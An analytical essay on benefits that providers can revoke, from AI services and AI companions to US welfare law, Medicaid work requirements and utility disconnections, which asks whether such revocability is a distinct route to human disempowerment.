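# AI-provided benefits that can be withdrawn, and what this means for human disempowerment

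## What makes a benefit revocable, and why it might matter

Many people now rely on AI systems for work, advice and company, and the supplier can usually withdraw them. How much this matters varies from person to person. Suppose two translators, Ana and Ben, subscribe to the same AI service and benefit equally from it while it runs. If the provider cut them both off tomorrow, Ana could switch in an afternoon to a rival service she already knows well. Ben might lose his livelihood, because he has years of glossaries and client notes stored with the provider, has not translated unaided for a long time, and knows of no rival that covers his languages.

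A revocable benefit is a good or service that its provider, or someone with power over the provider, can withdraw from a person who relies on it. Writers on AI and human power have mostly asked how large the benefits of AI will be and how much say people will keep in how society runs. It is unclear whether the power to withdraw benefits is a separate way for people to lose power or a by-product of their having too little say.

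### Degrees of revocability

An entitlement is the opposite of a purely revocable benefit. The recipient has a legal claim to it, and the provider can end it only on stated grounds and by a set procedure. The provider lacks discretion, which is the freedom to withdraw a benefit without having to justify the decision to anyone who could overrule it. Most benefits fall between the two. For example, a subscription contract may require a month's notice but let the company end the service for any reason.

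Where a benefit falls on this scale depends on who can withdraw it, on what grounds, with how much notice, and how much the recipient would lose. The company that offers the product may not be the only one able to withdraw it. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) follows users in China who lost AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or partners, during a change in national AI regulation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists business failure and changes of strategy among the reasons a company may stop supporting a companion, and finds few norms or requirements that would make the company plan for continuity or help its users move. A company that goes bankrupt has no choice about withdrawing its service. Its users still lose the benefit, but nobody could have demanded something from them in exchange for keeping it available.

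How much a withdrawal harms the recipient depends on the fallback, which is what a person can still get or do without the benefit, and on the exit cost, which is what a person gives up to leave a provider, in money, time, data, skills or relationships. Fallbacks can be very unequal. In one of the discussions in *When AI Companions Disappear*, someone recommended rebuilding a lost companion on local hardware, and got the answer "I do not have a computer". In another, a commenter worried that the next service might also remove its agents or change its models. A fallback that is itself revocable gives less protection than it seems to. These are single comments, so they show that fallbacks differ but not how often people lack one.

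### Withdrawal loss, risk and leverage

The withdrawal loss is how much worse off a person is after withdrawal. Write V for the value of the benefit, F for the value of the fallback and C for the cost of moving to it:

withdrawal loss = V − F + C

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The service is worth 100 to both translators, in whatever unit one likes.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
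| Value of the benefit | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the fallback | 90 | 20 |
| Cost of moving | 5 | 10 |
| Withdrawal loss | 15 | 90 |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance of withdrawal | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Most that a threat could extract | 15 | 90 |

Multiplying the loss by its probability gives a small expected loss for both translators, and Ben's is only 0.90 on a benefit worth 100. But if the provider threatens to withdraw the service unless Ben accepts a demand, the chance of withdrawal goes from 1% to almost zero if he complies and almost 100% if he refuses. He therefore compares the demand with the full loss of 90. The provider's leverage is what it could extract in this way, and the withdrawal loss is the upper limit. Actual leverage may be much lower, because the threat has to be credible and carrying it out may lose the provider money or damage its reputation.

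Leverage in this sense depends little on the size of the benefit. A service worth 1,000, with a fallback worth 990 and a moving cost of 5, leaves a withdrawal loss of 15, the same as in Ana's case. This is an old idea in sociology. Emerson (1962) proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* that an actor depends more on another when it cares more about the goals the other controls, and less when it can reach those goals more easily elsewhere.

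Some of the best quantitative evidence concerns countries, not individuals. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) models disputes that arise after countries have settled their trade plans, when an importer can no longer easily switch suppliers. An exporter can then threaten to stop selling, and it can extract more where it supplies a larger share of the importer's purchases and where substitutes are poor. The importer can threaten to retaliate, so the exporter's leverage depends on how much more the importer needs the trade than the exporter does. When China halted exports of critical minerals to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan was buying about 87% of its supply from China, which controlled 97% of world production.

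Using data from 2001 to 2021, Liu and Yang found that a one-standard-deviation rise in one country's power over another increased engagement and negotiation between them by 38.4% on average in the following year. The effect was larger in sectors whose goods are hard to replace. They could not observe what would have happened without the negotiations, so the result shows that unequal dependence leads countries to negotiate but doesn't measure how much the stronger side gains. A single AI subscriber is probably in a worse position than the weaker country, because the subscriber has almost nothing to threaten in return.

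### Exit and voice

The trade model tests predictions that the economist Albert O. Hirschman published in 1945, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Hirschman's later book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can respond when dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a state. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, protest and propose improvements, which he called voice.

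Exit works best when people have somewhere else to go. Where leaving is impossible, expensive or traumatic, they have to rely more on voice, which takes time, often needs many people to act together, and can provoke reprisals. Complaints carry more weight when the customer could plausibly leave, but if the most demanding customers do leave, those who stay may be ignored.

The withdrawal loss also affects when it makes sense to leave, because a person who leaves gives up the same benefit, and falls back on the same alternative, as a person whom the provider cuts off. (Someone who chooses to leave may lose somewhat less, since they have time to save their data.) In the example, Ana would be better off leaving once the service fell from 100 to below 85, which is her fallback minus her moving cost, but Ben would be better off leaving only once it fell below 10. The provider can therefore neglect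 Ben far more than Ana before he has reason to leave, even if it never threatens anybody.

Users of AI companions have tried both exit (leaving) and voice (protesting). *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who failed to leave and kept renewing a paid plan because losing access "felt unbearable". It also describes a user who could not tolerate waiting for access to return and built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool. Some of the Chinese users cancelled subscriptions or uninstalled the applications, while others urged continued advocacy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) applies Hirschman's terms to protests over the withdrawal of an OpenAI model, drawing on earlier research in which protest becomes more likely when exit is difficult and channels for voice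 are limited. It found that whether users saw exit as possible depended on what they thought the companion was. To users who thought of it as bound to the platform, moving it elsewhere made no sense. Making data easier to transfer would not remove that obstacle, though it would help users with more practical ones.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The discussion so far has been about a company providing a benefit to a single user, but the larger worry is about humanity as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

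They begin by observing that these large systems currently serve human preferences fairly well, although nothing guarantees it. The systems do so because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, which closely resemble Hirschman's voice and exit, and because the systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people.

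Both controls would weaken if AI supplied the labour and the thought. Workers would lose the wages that made them worth serving as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would need its citizens less, as some oil-funded governments do, a worry also called the intelligence curse. An automated security force would have no officers who might refuse an order. Where economies and states already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one area would then cause losses in others, for instance when companies use their wealth to shape regulation and so grow wealthier. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to secure the means of survival.

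Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in the argument all reinforce the decline, even though people who see themselves losing out tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. He seems right that the argument makes the decline too smooth, but his examples do less to show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress it. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of people who would defend the AI industry because their livelihoods depend on it, so dependence could weaken the resistance he expects.

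Another criticism, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, is that humans would still own capital after wages had vanished and could tax whatever AI systems earned. On this view, the danger is AI systems with the wrong goals, or a few people holding most of the power, and gradual disempowerment is not a separate risk. *Also very rough response* rejects this, at least if "aligned" AI means AI that does roughly what its developer wants. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors adds, while admitting to being unsure, that even fully loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems such as arms races. The ownership point is a good one for people who own capital, but by the critic's own estimate they would be a small fraction of humanity. Everyone else would presumably live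 on what owners or governments chose to pass on.

### What revocability would add

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of their scenario in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. They also note that if the state responds by redistributing AI wealth to citizens who no longer earn or pay much tax, it gains "economic leverage over humans". They mention this only in passing, but the point also applies to benefits other than income. People could have ample incomes, excellent medical advice, patient tutors and agreeable company, all supplied by AI and all revocable at the discretion of a company or government agency. Statistics on wealth and health would not reveal a problem, and neither would a record of past withdrawals if there had never been any. Yet each person could lose almost everything by displeasing the provider. Some philosophers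 call this condition domination, even if the provider never acts.

A sceptic will say that revocability is merely a symptom of lost influence. People who still controlled their governments would pass laws to turn such benefits into entitlements, so if they cannot, they lack influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues more hopefully that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for disempowerment outside the economy are political. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also support the sceptic. They accept that people could be prosperous and still permanently without influence, but they do not count delegation to AI as disempowerment so long as humans retain decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Replacement options are fallbacks and the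 rest is influence, so revocability seems to add nothing to these conditions. A human-power metric, which scores how many different goals a person can attain and how reliably, might also count a precarious benefit for less than a secure one without a separate term for revocability.

For individuals, having a vote and having secure benefits are separate matters. A foreign resident may have no vote but still draw a pension that the courts will enforce, while a citizen with a vote may depend for work on a service that the provider can end tomorrow. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes illegitimate power over people from two other losses: the capacity to build a good life, and humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. The citizen has suffered neither loss but is exposed to the provider's power. Revocability also differs from the personal kind of disempowerment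 in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which depends on whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values. The citizen could do both and still be just as dependent on the service.

Against the sceptic, revocability can also cause a loss of influence rather than result from it. Hirschman observed that voice invites reprisals, and a provider with discretion can easily punish complaints by withdrawing the benefit. People who might lose an income or an essential tool by complaining have a reason to keep quiet, whatever their formal rights. How often this happens is an empirical question, which the trade evidence does not settle because it concerns states that can retaliate.

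The sceptic's case that revocability differs little from lost influence gets stronger as the scale of disempowerment grows. An entitlement is only as secure as the courts and legislatures that uphold it. If AI systems or a handful of people came to control those institutions, they could rewrite any entitlement they disliked, and depending on their discretion for benefits would be practically much the same as having no influence over them. Revocability is easiest to distinguish from lost influence where the legal order still works but doesn't protect some people's benefits.

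## Welfare benefits: from privilege to entitlement to conditions

In the 1950s, millions of people in the United States relied on public benefits that the law barely protected, even though the country had working courts and regular elections. Since then, judges have given recipients some protection from officials, while legislatures have attached new conditions to the benefits. Few other revocable benefits have such a long record of how providers use the power to withdraw them.

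### Flemming v. Nestor

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913. He and his employers paid into Social Security, the federal pension system, from 1936 until 1955, when he qualified for a pension that the Cato Institute puts at $55.60 a month. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation, and in 1954 it took away the pensions of people deported on certain grounds, including this one. The government deported Nestor in July 1956 and soon stopped paying him.

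In Flemming v. Nestor (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cut by five votes to four. The majority held that a pension was unlike a private annuity because its size depended on a worker's earnings record, not on how much tax he had paid. It reasoned that recognising "accrued property rights" in pensions would make the system less flexible, and noted that Congress had expressly reserved the right to alter or repeal any part of it. The majority therefore held that the Constitution barred a cut only if it was patently arbitrary and had no rational justification. It found this cut constitutional because Congress could rationally have preferred to pay people who would spend the money in the United States.

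Nestor had procedural protection. The government notified his wife, he asked the agency to reverse its decision, and a federal district court ruled for him before the Supreme Court reversed. But the officials had applied the statute correctly, so no hearing could have uncovered a mistake.

The majority had a point about flexibility, since Congress could hardly run a pension system for generations if it could never revise a promise. But most such revisions, like a higher retirement age, affect everyone in a similar position, whereas Congress had used the same power to single out a small group for their past political associations.

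### Reich's argument about dependence

In *The New Property* (1964), Charles Reich, who taught law at Yale, treated the ruling as a threat to far more people than deported Communists. He observed that government had become a major source of wealth through pensions, welfare payments, public jobs, subsidies, contracts and the licences that many occupations required. In 1961, governments at all levels spent about $165 billion, while Americans' total personal income was about $416 billion. Much of people's dependence on government was involuntary. Social Security taxes, for instance, left workers with less to save for themselves.

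Courts had often regarded such benefits as gifts, or "gratuities". On this view, a state with no duty to give a benefit could revoke it at will. It could also attach any condition it liked, because the power to refuse a benefit seemed to include the lesser power to offer it with conditions. Reich objected that these conditions could reach into parts of life that the government had no authority to control directly.

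He gave many examples. In Chicago, investigators made surprise visits to mothers on welfare after midnight, looking for a man whose presence might end the payments. At one home, a teenage son answered the door at three in the morning and two men pushed past him. They found nobody and came back several weeks later. The mothers had a constitutional right to refuse a search, but they could lose their income if they did. Albert Cohen, an attorney for 39 years, lost his right to practise in New York after he invoked the privilege against self-incrimination during an inquiry into lawyers' conduct. In 1941 a New York court told a man on public assistance, who had chosen a rough place to sleep, that he could not "defy the standards and conventions of civilized society" at public expense.

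Reich picked these cases to make an argument, so we cannot infer from them how often officials used their power. But that power affected people with votes, education and professional standing, which is some evidence against the sceptical view that people's benefits are revocable only because they have too little political influence.

Reich wanted benefits to work more like property. The government has to justify interfering with what a person owns, but someone who lives on a gratuity has to justify himself to the giver. Reich didn't think public benefits were different because they came from the state, since much American land had also begun as government grants with conditions attached. He also didn't think property was natural, since society protected landowners because it wanted them to be independent.

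He proposed that government should not be able to "buy up" constitutional rights by attaching conditions to benefits, that conditions should be relevant to the benefit's purpose, and that nobody should lose a benefit without a fair procedure. He went further for pensions, unemployment pay and public assistance, arguing that people should hold them as of right. Government would punish most violations with civil or criminal penalties and confiscate benefits only as a last resort. If public policy required taking a benefit from someone who had done nothing wrong, the government might owe compensation.

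The Supreme Court had already begun to limit conditions. In 1963, as Reich recounts, it ruled that South Carolina could not deny unemployment pay to a Seventh-day Adventist for refusing to work on Saturdays, her Sabbath. The denial put the same kind of pressure on her religion as a fine would have.

### What Goldberg v. Kelly required

Six years after Reich's article, the U.S. Supreme Court cited it in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) and said it might be realistic to regard welfare as more like property than a gratuity. The case concerned New Yorkers who had lost welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

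New York already gave recipients seven days' notice, reasons, and a chance to send a written statement to a senior official. They could have a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that this was not enough, and that before ending welfare payments a state must provide:

- notice in good time, with detailed reasons
- a chance for the recipient to present evidence and arguments in person and to question hostile witnesses
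- permission to bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of the reasons and the evidence behind them

The Court required a hearing before termination because welfare recipients have no other resources, so wrongly cutting off an eligible person takes away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to find food and rent money also leaves less time and energy to fight the decision. In the earlier formula, the fallback is worth almost nothing, so the withdrawal loss is nearly the whole value of the benefit. New York's rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, but the state's lawyers conceded that it did not keep to those limits.

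Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, with no prospect of recovering the money. He also predicted that officials would respond by investigating applicants exhaustively before enrolling them, so that many needy people would wait longer or never receive anything. Any protection that makes a benefit hard to withdraw carries this risk, since a provider can avoid the burden by offering the benefit to fewer people. The risk is a better argument for quick hearings and quick enrolment than for letting officials stop payments before hearing the recipient.

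Resnik (2020), in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, points out that Reich had called for limits on both the substance and the procedure of government decisions. Goldberg mainly provided the procedural limits. A hearing could establish whether DeJesus used drugs, but Goldberg did not decide whether, if he did, the city could make his income depend on accepting treatment.

### How Mathews v. Eldridge narrowed it

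George Eldridge, whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), had received federal disability benefits since 1968, initially for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the payments stopped after July. He sued for the kind of hearing that *Goldberg* had required for welfare recipients.

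The Court refused. It held that the procedure due to a person depends on three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

The Court did not turn the factors into a formula, but one can approximate its reasoning by saying that a safeguard is worth having when

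reduction in the chance of wrongful loss × harm from wrongful loss > cost of the safeguard per case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hearing costs $600 and cuts the chance of a wrongful termination from 10% to 4%. The hearing is worth holding if a wrongful termination does more than $10,000 of harm, because cutting the chance of a $10,000 harm by 6 percentage points is worth $600.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. The majority thought the harm would usually be smaller than in Goldberg, because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on being poor. A hearing would improve accuracy less, since medical reports are easy to submit in writing, and recipients could already see the evidence through a representative and reply to it. The cost of hearings might also reduce the money available for deserving claimants. A recipient could still have a full hearing after the payments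 stopped, with back pay if he won.

In judging the harm, the majority optimistically assumed that other public assistance would be available to a family that fell below subsistence. But the main federal welfare programme for disabled people used the same definition of disability, so the finding that ended someone's insurance payments could also disqualify him from that programme. The majority answered that food stamps and local welfare were still available. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge, his wife and their children had reportedly lost their home to foreclosure, had their furniture repossessed and had to sleep in one bed.

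The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the reversal rates they cited ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed. The higher rate leaves out everyone who did not appeal, some of whom presumably had weak cases. The lower rate treats the decisions in those cases as correct, although some people may have given up. Recipients could also submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision was wrong when the agency made it.

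Another gap in the Mathews test, which matters more for revocable benefits in general, is that it counts only the mistakes a safeguard prevents. A hearing also makes it harder for an official to extract favours or obedience by threatening to stop a payment, since the official would have to defend the decision to someone impartial. A department that never wrongly ended a payment could still have a great deal of leverage over the people it paid, and the three factors would give little reason to restrain it.

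### What legislatures can take back

Hearings constrain the officials who apply a statute, but they do not prevent Congress from replacing it. In 1996 Congress abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main programme in Goldberg, and created Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gives states fixed grants, imposes work requirements and generally limits federally funded aid to five years in a lifetime. Congress specified that the new law created no individual entitlement to assistance, though states could still create entitlements under their own rules.

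An entitlement therefore protects people against officials more than against legislatures. That protection still matters, because an official can quietly single out one person, while a legislature usually has to act in public and by general rule. But Nestor's case shows that a legislature can target a narrow group, and people on welfare are a minority that other voters may not care to defend. A legislature can cut even a payment that goes to nearly everyone, such as Alaska's annual dividend from its oil wealth.

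Super's *A New New Property* (2013) concludes that procedural rights have largely failed to give poor people the security that Reich wanted. Repeated cuts to antipoverty programmes and growing inequality of wealth produced the disempowerment that Reich feared, but concentrated it in one part of society. A hearing helps only people who learn of it in time, can attend, and have a rule that supports their claim.

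These constitutional protections apply to governments and generally not to private companies. Some customers of publicly owned utilities have a right to due process before disconnection, but a subscriber to a company's AI service has to rely on the contract and any legislation that covers it.

### Losing the benefit as a penalty

Conditionality means that recipients lose a benefit if they don't behave as required. It can exist even when officials have no discretion. If a statute makes failure to look for work a ground for ending payments, an official may have no choice about applying it, and the recipient still has to look for work or go without. Power over the recipient's conduct then lies with whoever wrote the rule. People who break the condition lose the benefit, people who meet it may still lose the benefit because of paperwork, and people who never lose it may change how they live to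 keep it. A remedy for one of these harms can leave the others in place.

Britain has long used sanctions, which are deliberate penalties that reduce or stop a claimant's payments for a set period. The Welfare Conditionality project, a collaboration between six universities, studied their effects from 2013 to 2018. It interviewed 481 people who were subject to conditions, up to three times each, and found that sanctions did little to move people into work and commonly led to debt, hardship and worse health. Some people stopped dealing with the benefits system altogether. When people made lasting progress, good personal support was usually part of the reason. Repeated interviews are a good way to learn how a sanction affects someone's life, but without a comparison group they cannot establish how many people would have found work anyway.

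The UK government's study, *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023), used administrative records to compare sanctioned and unsanctioned people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Sanctioned claimants were slower to move into paid work and earned somewhat less when they did. But sanctioned claimants may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the records don't show. The comparison also cannot measure deterrence, because the unsanctioned claimants could have been sanctioned too.

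Evidence from Switzerland is more favorable to sanctions, at least on employment. *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2013) found that both warnings and actual cuts led unemployed people to find jobs faster. However, the cuts also led to jobs that paid less and ended sooner, and the net effect on later income was negative. People under pressure seem to accept worse offers, as one would expect when a threat makes waiting for a better one less worthwhile.

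### Losing the benefit through paperwork

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to complete 80 hours a month of work or other approved activities and report those hours online. Anyone who fell short for three months lost coverage for the rest of the calendar year. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018. A federal judge halted the policy in March 2019.

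Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone. They compared changes among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group subject to the state's work requirement, with changes among other age groups and in three other states. The uninsured share of the target group rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, and they found no significant change in employment. More than 95% of the people subject to the requirement appeared to meet it already or to qualify for an exemption. Many had not heard of it or were confused about how to report.

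These figures suggest that most of the people who lost coverage had done nothing the rule was meant to punish. They worked, but the state had no record of it. In a follow-up survey, about half of those who lost Medicaid reported serious trouble with medical debt, and more than half had delayed care because of the cost. Most of the coverage losses reversed in 2019, after the court's order.

President Trump's 2025 budget law extends welfare conditions to Medicaid by requiring many adults in the program to show that they are working, studying or doing some other qualifying activity. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. States were due to enforce the requirement from January 2027, but Nebraska chose to begin eight months early.

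Nebraska's early results resemble those from Arkansas. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) attributes the mounting losses of coverage to red tape, and Galewitz's *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from later data. A cancer patient was among those told that they had lost coverage. These results show that the administrative problem has recurred since Arkansas, but a few months in one state cannot settle whether the rule will raise employment.

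Galewitz reports that on 13 November 2026 the Trump administration offered to let the other states wait until July 2027 before they begin dropping people. They have until 11 December to decide. The delay could prevent many wrongful losses if states use it to check employment records automatically and ask people for documents only when those records are missing, but it would not help people who have not worked the required hours.

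### Changing behaviour to keep the benefit

The effect on people who never lose a benefit is the hardest to see because it doesn't appear in the figures for sanctions or coverage. One of the best measurements comes from Kentucky, which required some unemployed people to attend employment services or lose their benefits, and chose by lottery among claimants with similar profiles. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, found that those required to attend drew benefits for about two weeks less on average and earned more over the following year. Much of the effect came from people who stopped claiming soon after they got the letter telling them to attend, before they had received any services.

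Supporters of conditions would count that as a success, and the higher earnings suggest they would mostly be right. The Chicago mothers who opened their doors at night also changed their behaviour because of a threat, and a count of terminated payments would have missed them as well. The two cases differ in what the provider demanded. Looking for work is closely related to the purpose of unemployment pay, but letting an investigator search the wardrobe is a lot to demand in return for money to feed a child. Reich's test of relevance separates these cases fairly well, although demands such as the drug treatment in DeJesus's case remain very much open to argument.

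The only direct remedy for this kind of harm is to limit which conditions a provider may impose. Better procedure would not remove it. If a condition is objectionable, enforcing it with perfect accuracy increases the pressure to comply, because nobody can hope to break it undetected.

### Are conditions justified?

The moral case for conditions begins with reciprocity. Lawrence Mead argued in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) that people who live partly on the work of others should contribute something in return if they can. Stuart White, in *The Civic Minimum* (2003), accepts a version of this principle but holds that society can fairly demand a contribution only if it also gives people a fair share of opportunities. On either view, reciprocity does little to justify what happened in Arkansas, where nearly everyone subject to the rule was already doing what it asked or had an accepted reason not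 to. Reciprocity could justify a rule that reliably identified the few who could contribute but refused.

Conditions are also meant to give people an incentive to work. Evidence from Switzerland and Kentucky shows that they can get people into work faster, at least when those people are recently unemployed and the task is to find another job. The evidence from Britain and Arkansas is much less encouraging. A threat can only change the behaviour of people who could comply but otherwise would not, and few people on Medicaid in Arkansas seem to have been in that position. The penalty may even make people less likely to find work, since looking for a job is harder after losing an income or medical treatment.

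Defenders of conditions also appeal to public consent. If voters will pay for a generous programme only when it has conditions, insisting on an unconditional one could leave recipients with less. This is a serious argument, particularly because legislatures can repeal entitlements. But consent depends on what people think they are agreeing to. In a February 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, about six in ten Americans supported work requirements for Medicaid. Support fell to about a third when pollsters told respondents that most people on Medicaid already work and that many could lose coverage because of the paperwork.

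None of these arguments requires taking away the whole benefit as a penalty. In Arkansas, losing health insurance was far out of proportion to missing reports, and the threat gave the state far more leverage than it needed to get them filed. Reich's preference for ordinary penalties over forfeiture would fit here, since a reminder followed by a small charge could enforce the same duty while leaving the person insured.

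## Cutting off electricity and water

Losing electricity or water can harm a household more than losing a welfare payment, yet most people have to buy both from a company or a city department, which can disconnect them if they don't pay. These suppliers still have much less discretion than ordinary sellers, because American law generally requires them to serve anyone in their area who will pay and allows them to disconnect customers only on certain grounds.

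### The duty to serve

Lawyers call this obligation the duty to serve. In Tennessee, whose rules the U.S. Supreme Court later interpreted, a utility had to serve all the inhabitants of its city alike and could refuse only for "good and sufficient cause". Non-payment counted only if the customer owed the money. A company that disconnected someone over a disputed bill had to pay damages if the bill was wrong. A state appeals court explained in 1975 that a utility "should not be able to coerce a customer to pay a disputed claim".

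Under a rule like this, a supplier can have very little lawful leverage even though the withdrawal loss is huge. Most families would probably suffer more without electricity than Ben, the translator with years of notes stored with his AI provider, would without his AI service. But if the company can disconnect a family only for unpaid bills, it can gain nothing from the threat beyond the money it is already owed. It can't use the threat to search the house or to stop the family complaining about the service. Reich similarly argued that conditions on welfare should be relevant to the benefit's purpose.

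The duty to serve does not entitle customers to free electricity, so a company can follow every rule and still disconnect a family that cannot pay. Many states therefore add protections for the times when disconnection is most dangerous. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Tracking the Pernicious Challenge of Utility Disconnections* lists 17 states that restrict disconnection in cold weather by date or temperature, 24 that protect only customers who meet further conditions, and 9 with no cold-weather protection. Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., ban disconnection in both extreme heat and extreme cold, according to WTOP's *DC area power providers respond to groundbreaking report on electricity shutoffs* (2026).

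Many states also postpone disconnection when a doctor certifies that someone in the home is seriously ill. *Addressing energy insecurity* found that survey respondents who relied on an electronic medical device had higher odds of receiving a disconnection notice. A medical exemption helps them only if they know about it and can get the paperwork to the company in time.

### Memphis Light v. Craft and Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison

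Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis, Tennessee, in October 1972. It had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electricity meters, so the city's utility sent them two bills a month. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but he did the job badly and the second bill kept coming. The utility cut off their service five times. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, where nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her who could settle the dispute.

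In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Crafts by six votes to three. Tennessee law let the city utility end service only for cause, so customers were entitled to service and the utility could not take it away without due process. Applying the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the majority reasoned that even a short time without water or heating can threaten health, that hearing complaints would cost the utility little, and that billing mistakes were fairly common. In New York, 16% of the complaints that the state regulator investigated had ended in an adjustment for the customer. The utility therefore had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with authority to correct it before disconnection. This was far less than the hearing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* required before welfare benefits could be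 ended.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought customers could find out for themselves how to complain. He also thought they could pay the disputed bill and claim a refund, and that the risk of damages would make the utility careful. The majority replied that many people couldn't afford an unexpected bill, and that the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Courts had allowed utilities to disconnect people for a similar reason, which was that no company could practically sue thousands of customers over small debts. If neither side can afford to go to court, whoever controls the supply wins by default unless there is a cheaper way to settle the dispute.

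Catherine Jackson of York, Pennsylvania, had a weaker claim to her electricity than the Crafts. Metropolitan Edison, a private company, had closed her account for alleged non-payment in 1970 and then supplied the house under the name of another occupant, James Dodson. He left in August 1971 and nobody paid after that, though she said no bills came. In October an employee told her that someone had tampered with the meter. She denied knowing about it and asked the company to put the account in the name of Robert Jackson, later identified as her twelve-year-old son. Four days later the company disconnected her without further notice.

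In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974), the Court held, also by six votes to three, that she had no constitutional right to notice or a hearing, because the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private companies. The majority did not think it decisive that Pennsylvania regulated the company extensively, that the company might have a monopoly, or that electricity was essential. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that doctors, lawyers and a grocer selling a quart of milk are also regulated and provide arguably essential goods or services, but that this does not make everything they do an act of the state.

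The dissenting justices, whose opinions Gillman, Graber and Whittington excerpt in *American Constitutionalism*, paid more attention to the customer's position. Justice William Douglas noted that a modern home without power is likely to become unlivable, and that Metropolitan Edison was the city's only supplier. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that leaving private firms alone often preserves choice, but saw no such benefit in protecting "the only electric company in town".

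The two rulings made constitutional protection depend on who owned the utility. A family in York needed electricity as much as a family in Memphis and was no more able to switch suppliers. Jackson may well have owed the money, but the Court never decided that question.

The difference in customers' protection was smaller in practice than in constitutional law. Metropolitan Edison could disconnect people for non-payment only after reasonable notice, under rules it had filed with a state commission, while the Memphis utility was exempt from regulation by Tennessee's commission. States can therefore protect the customers of private companies even where the Constitution does not, but the amount of protection then depends on each state.

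### Who gets disconnected

The *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the latest national counts of final notices and disconnections for unpaid bills, and of subsequent reconnections.

| 2024, United States | Electricity | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Residential customers | 143.0 million | 74.0 million |
| Final notices | 94.9 million | 27.1 million |
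| Disconnections | 13.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Reconnections | 11.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Disconnections per 100 customers | 9.4 | 2.3 |

The table counts disconnections, so the same household can appear several times. The Energy and Policy Institute's *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information* reports 58 electricity disconnections per 100 customers at one Oklahoma company, but the share of customers who lost power could be lower than 58%. According to CBS News' *Americans are facing power shutoffs and mounting debt as energy costs surge*, most people get their power back within a few days.

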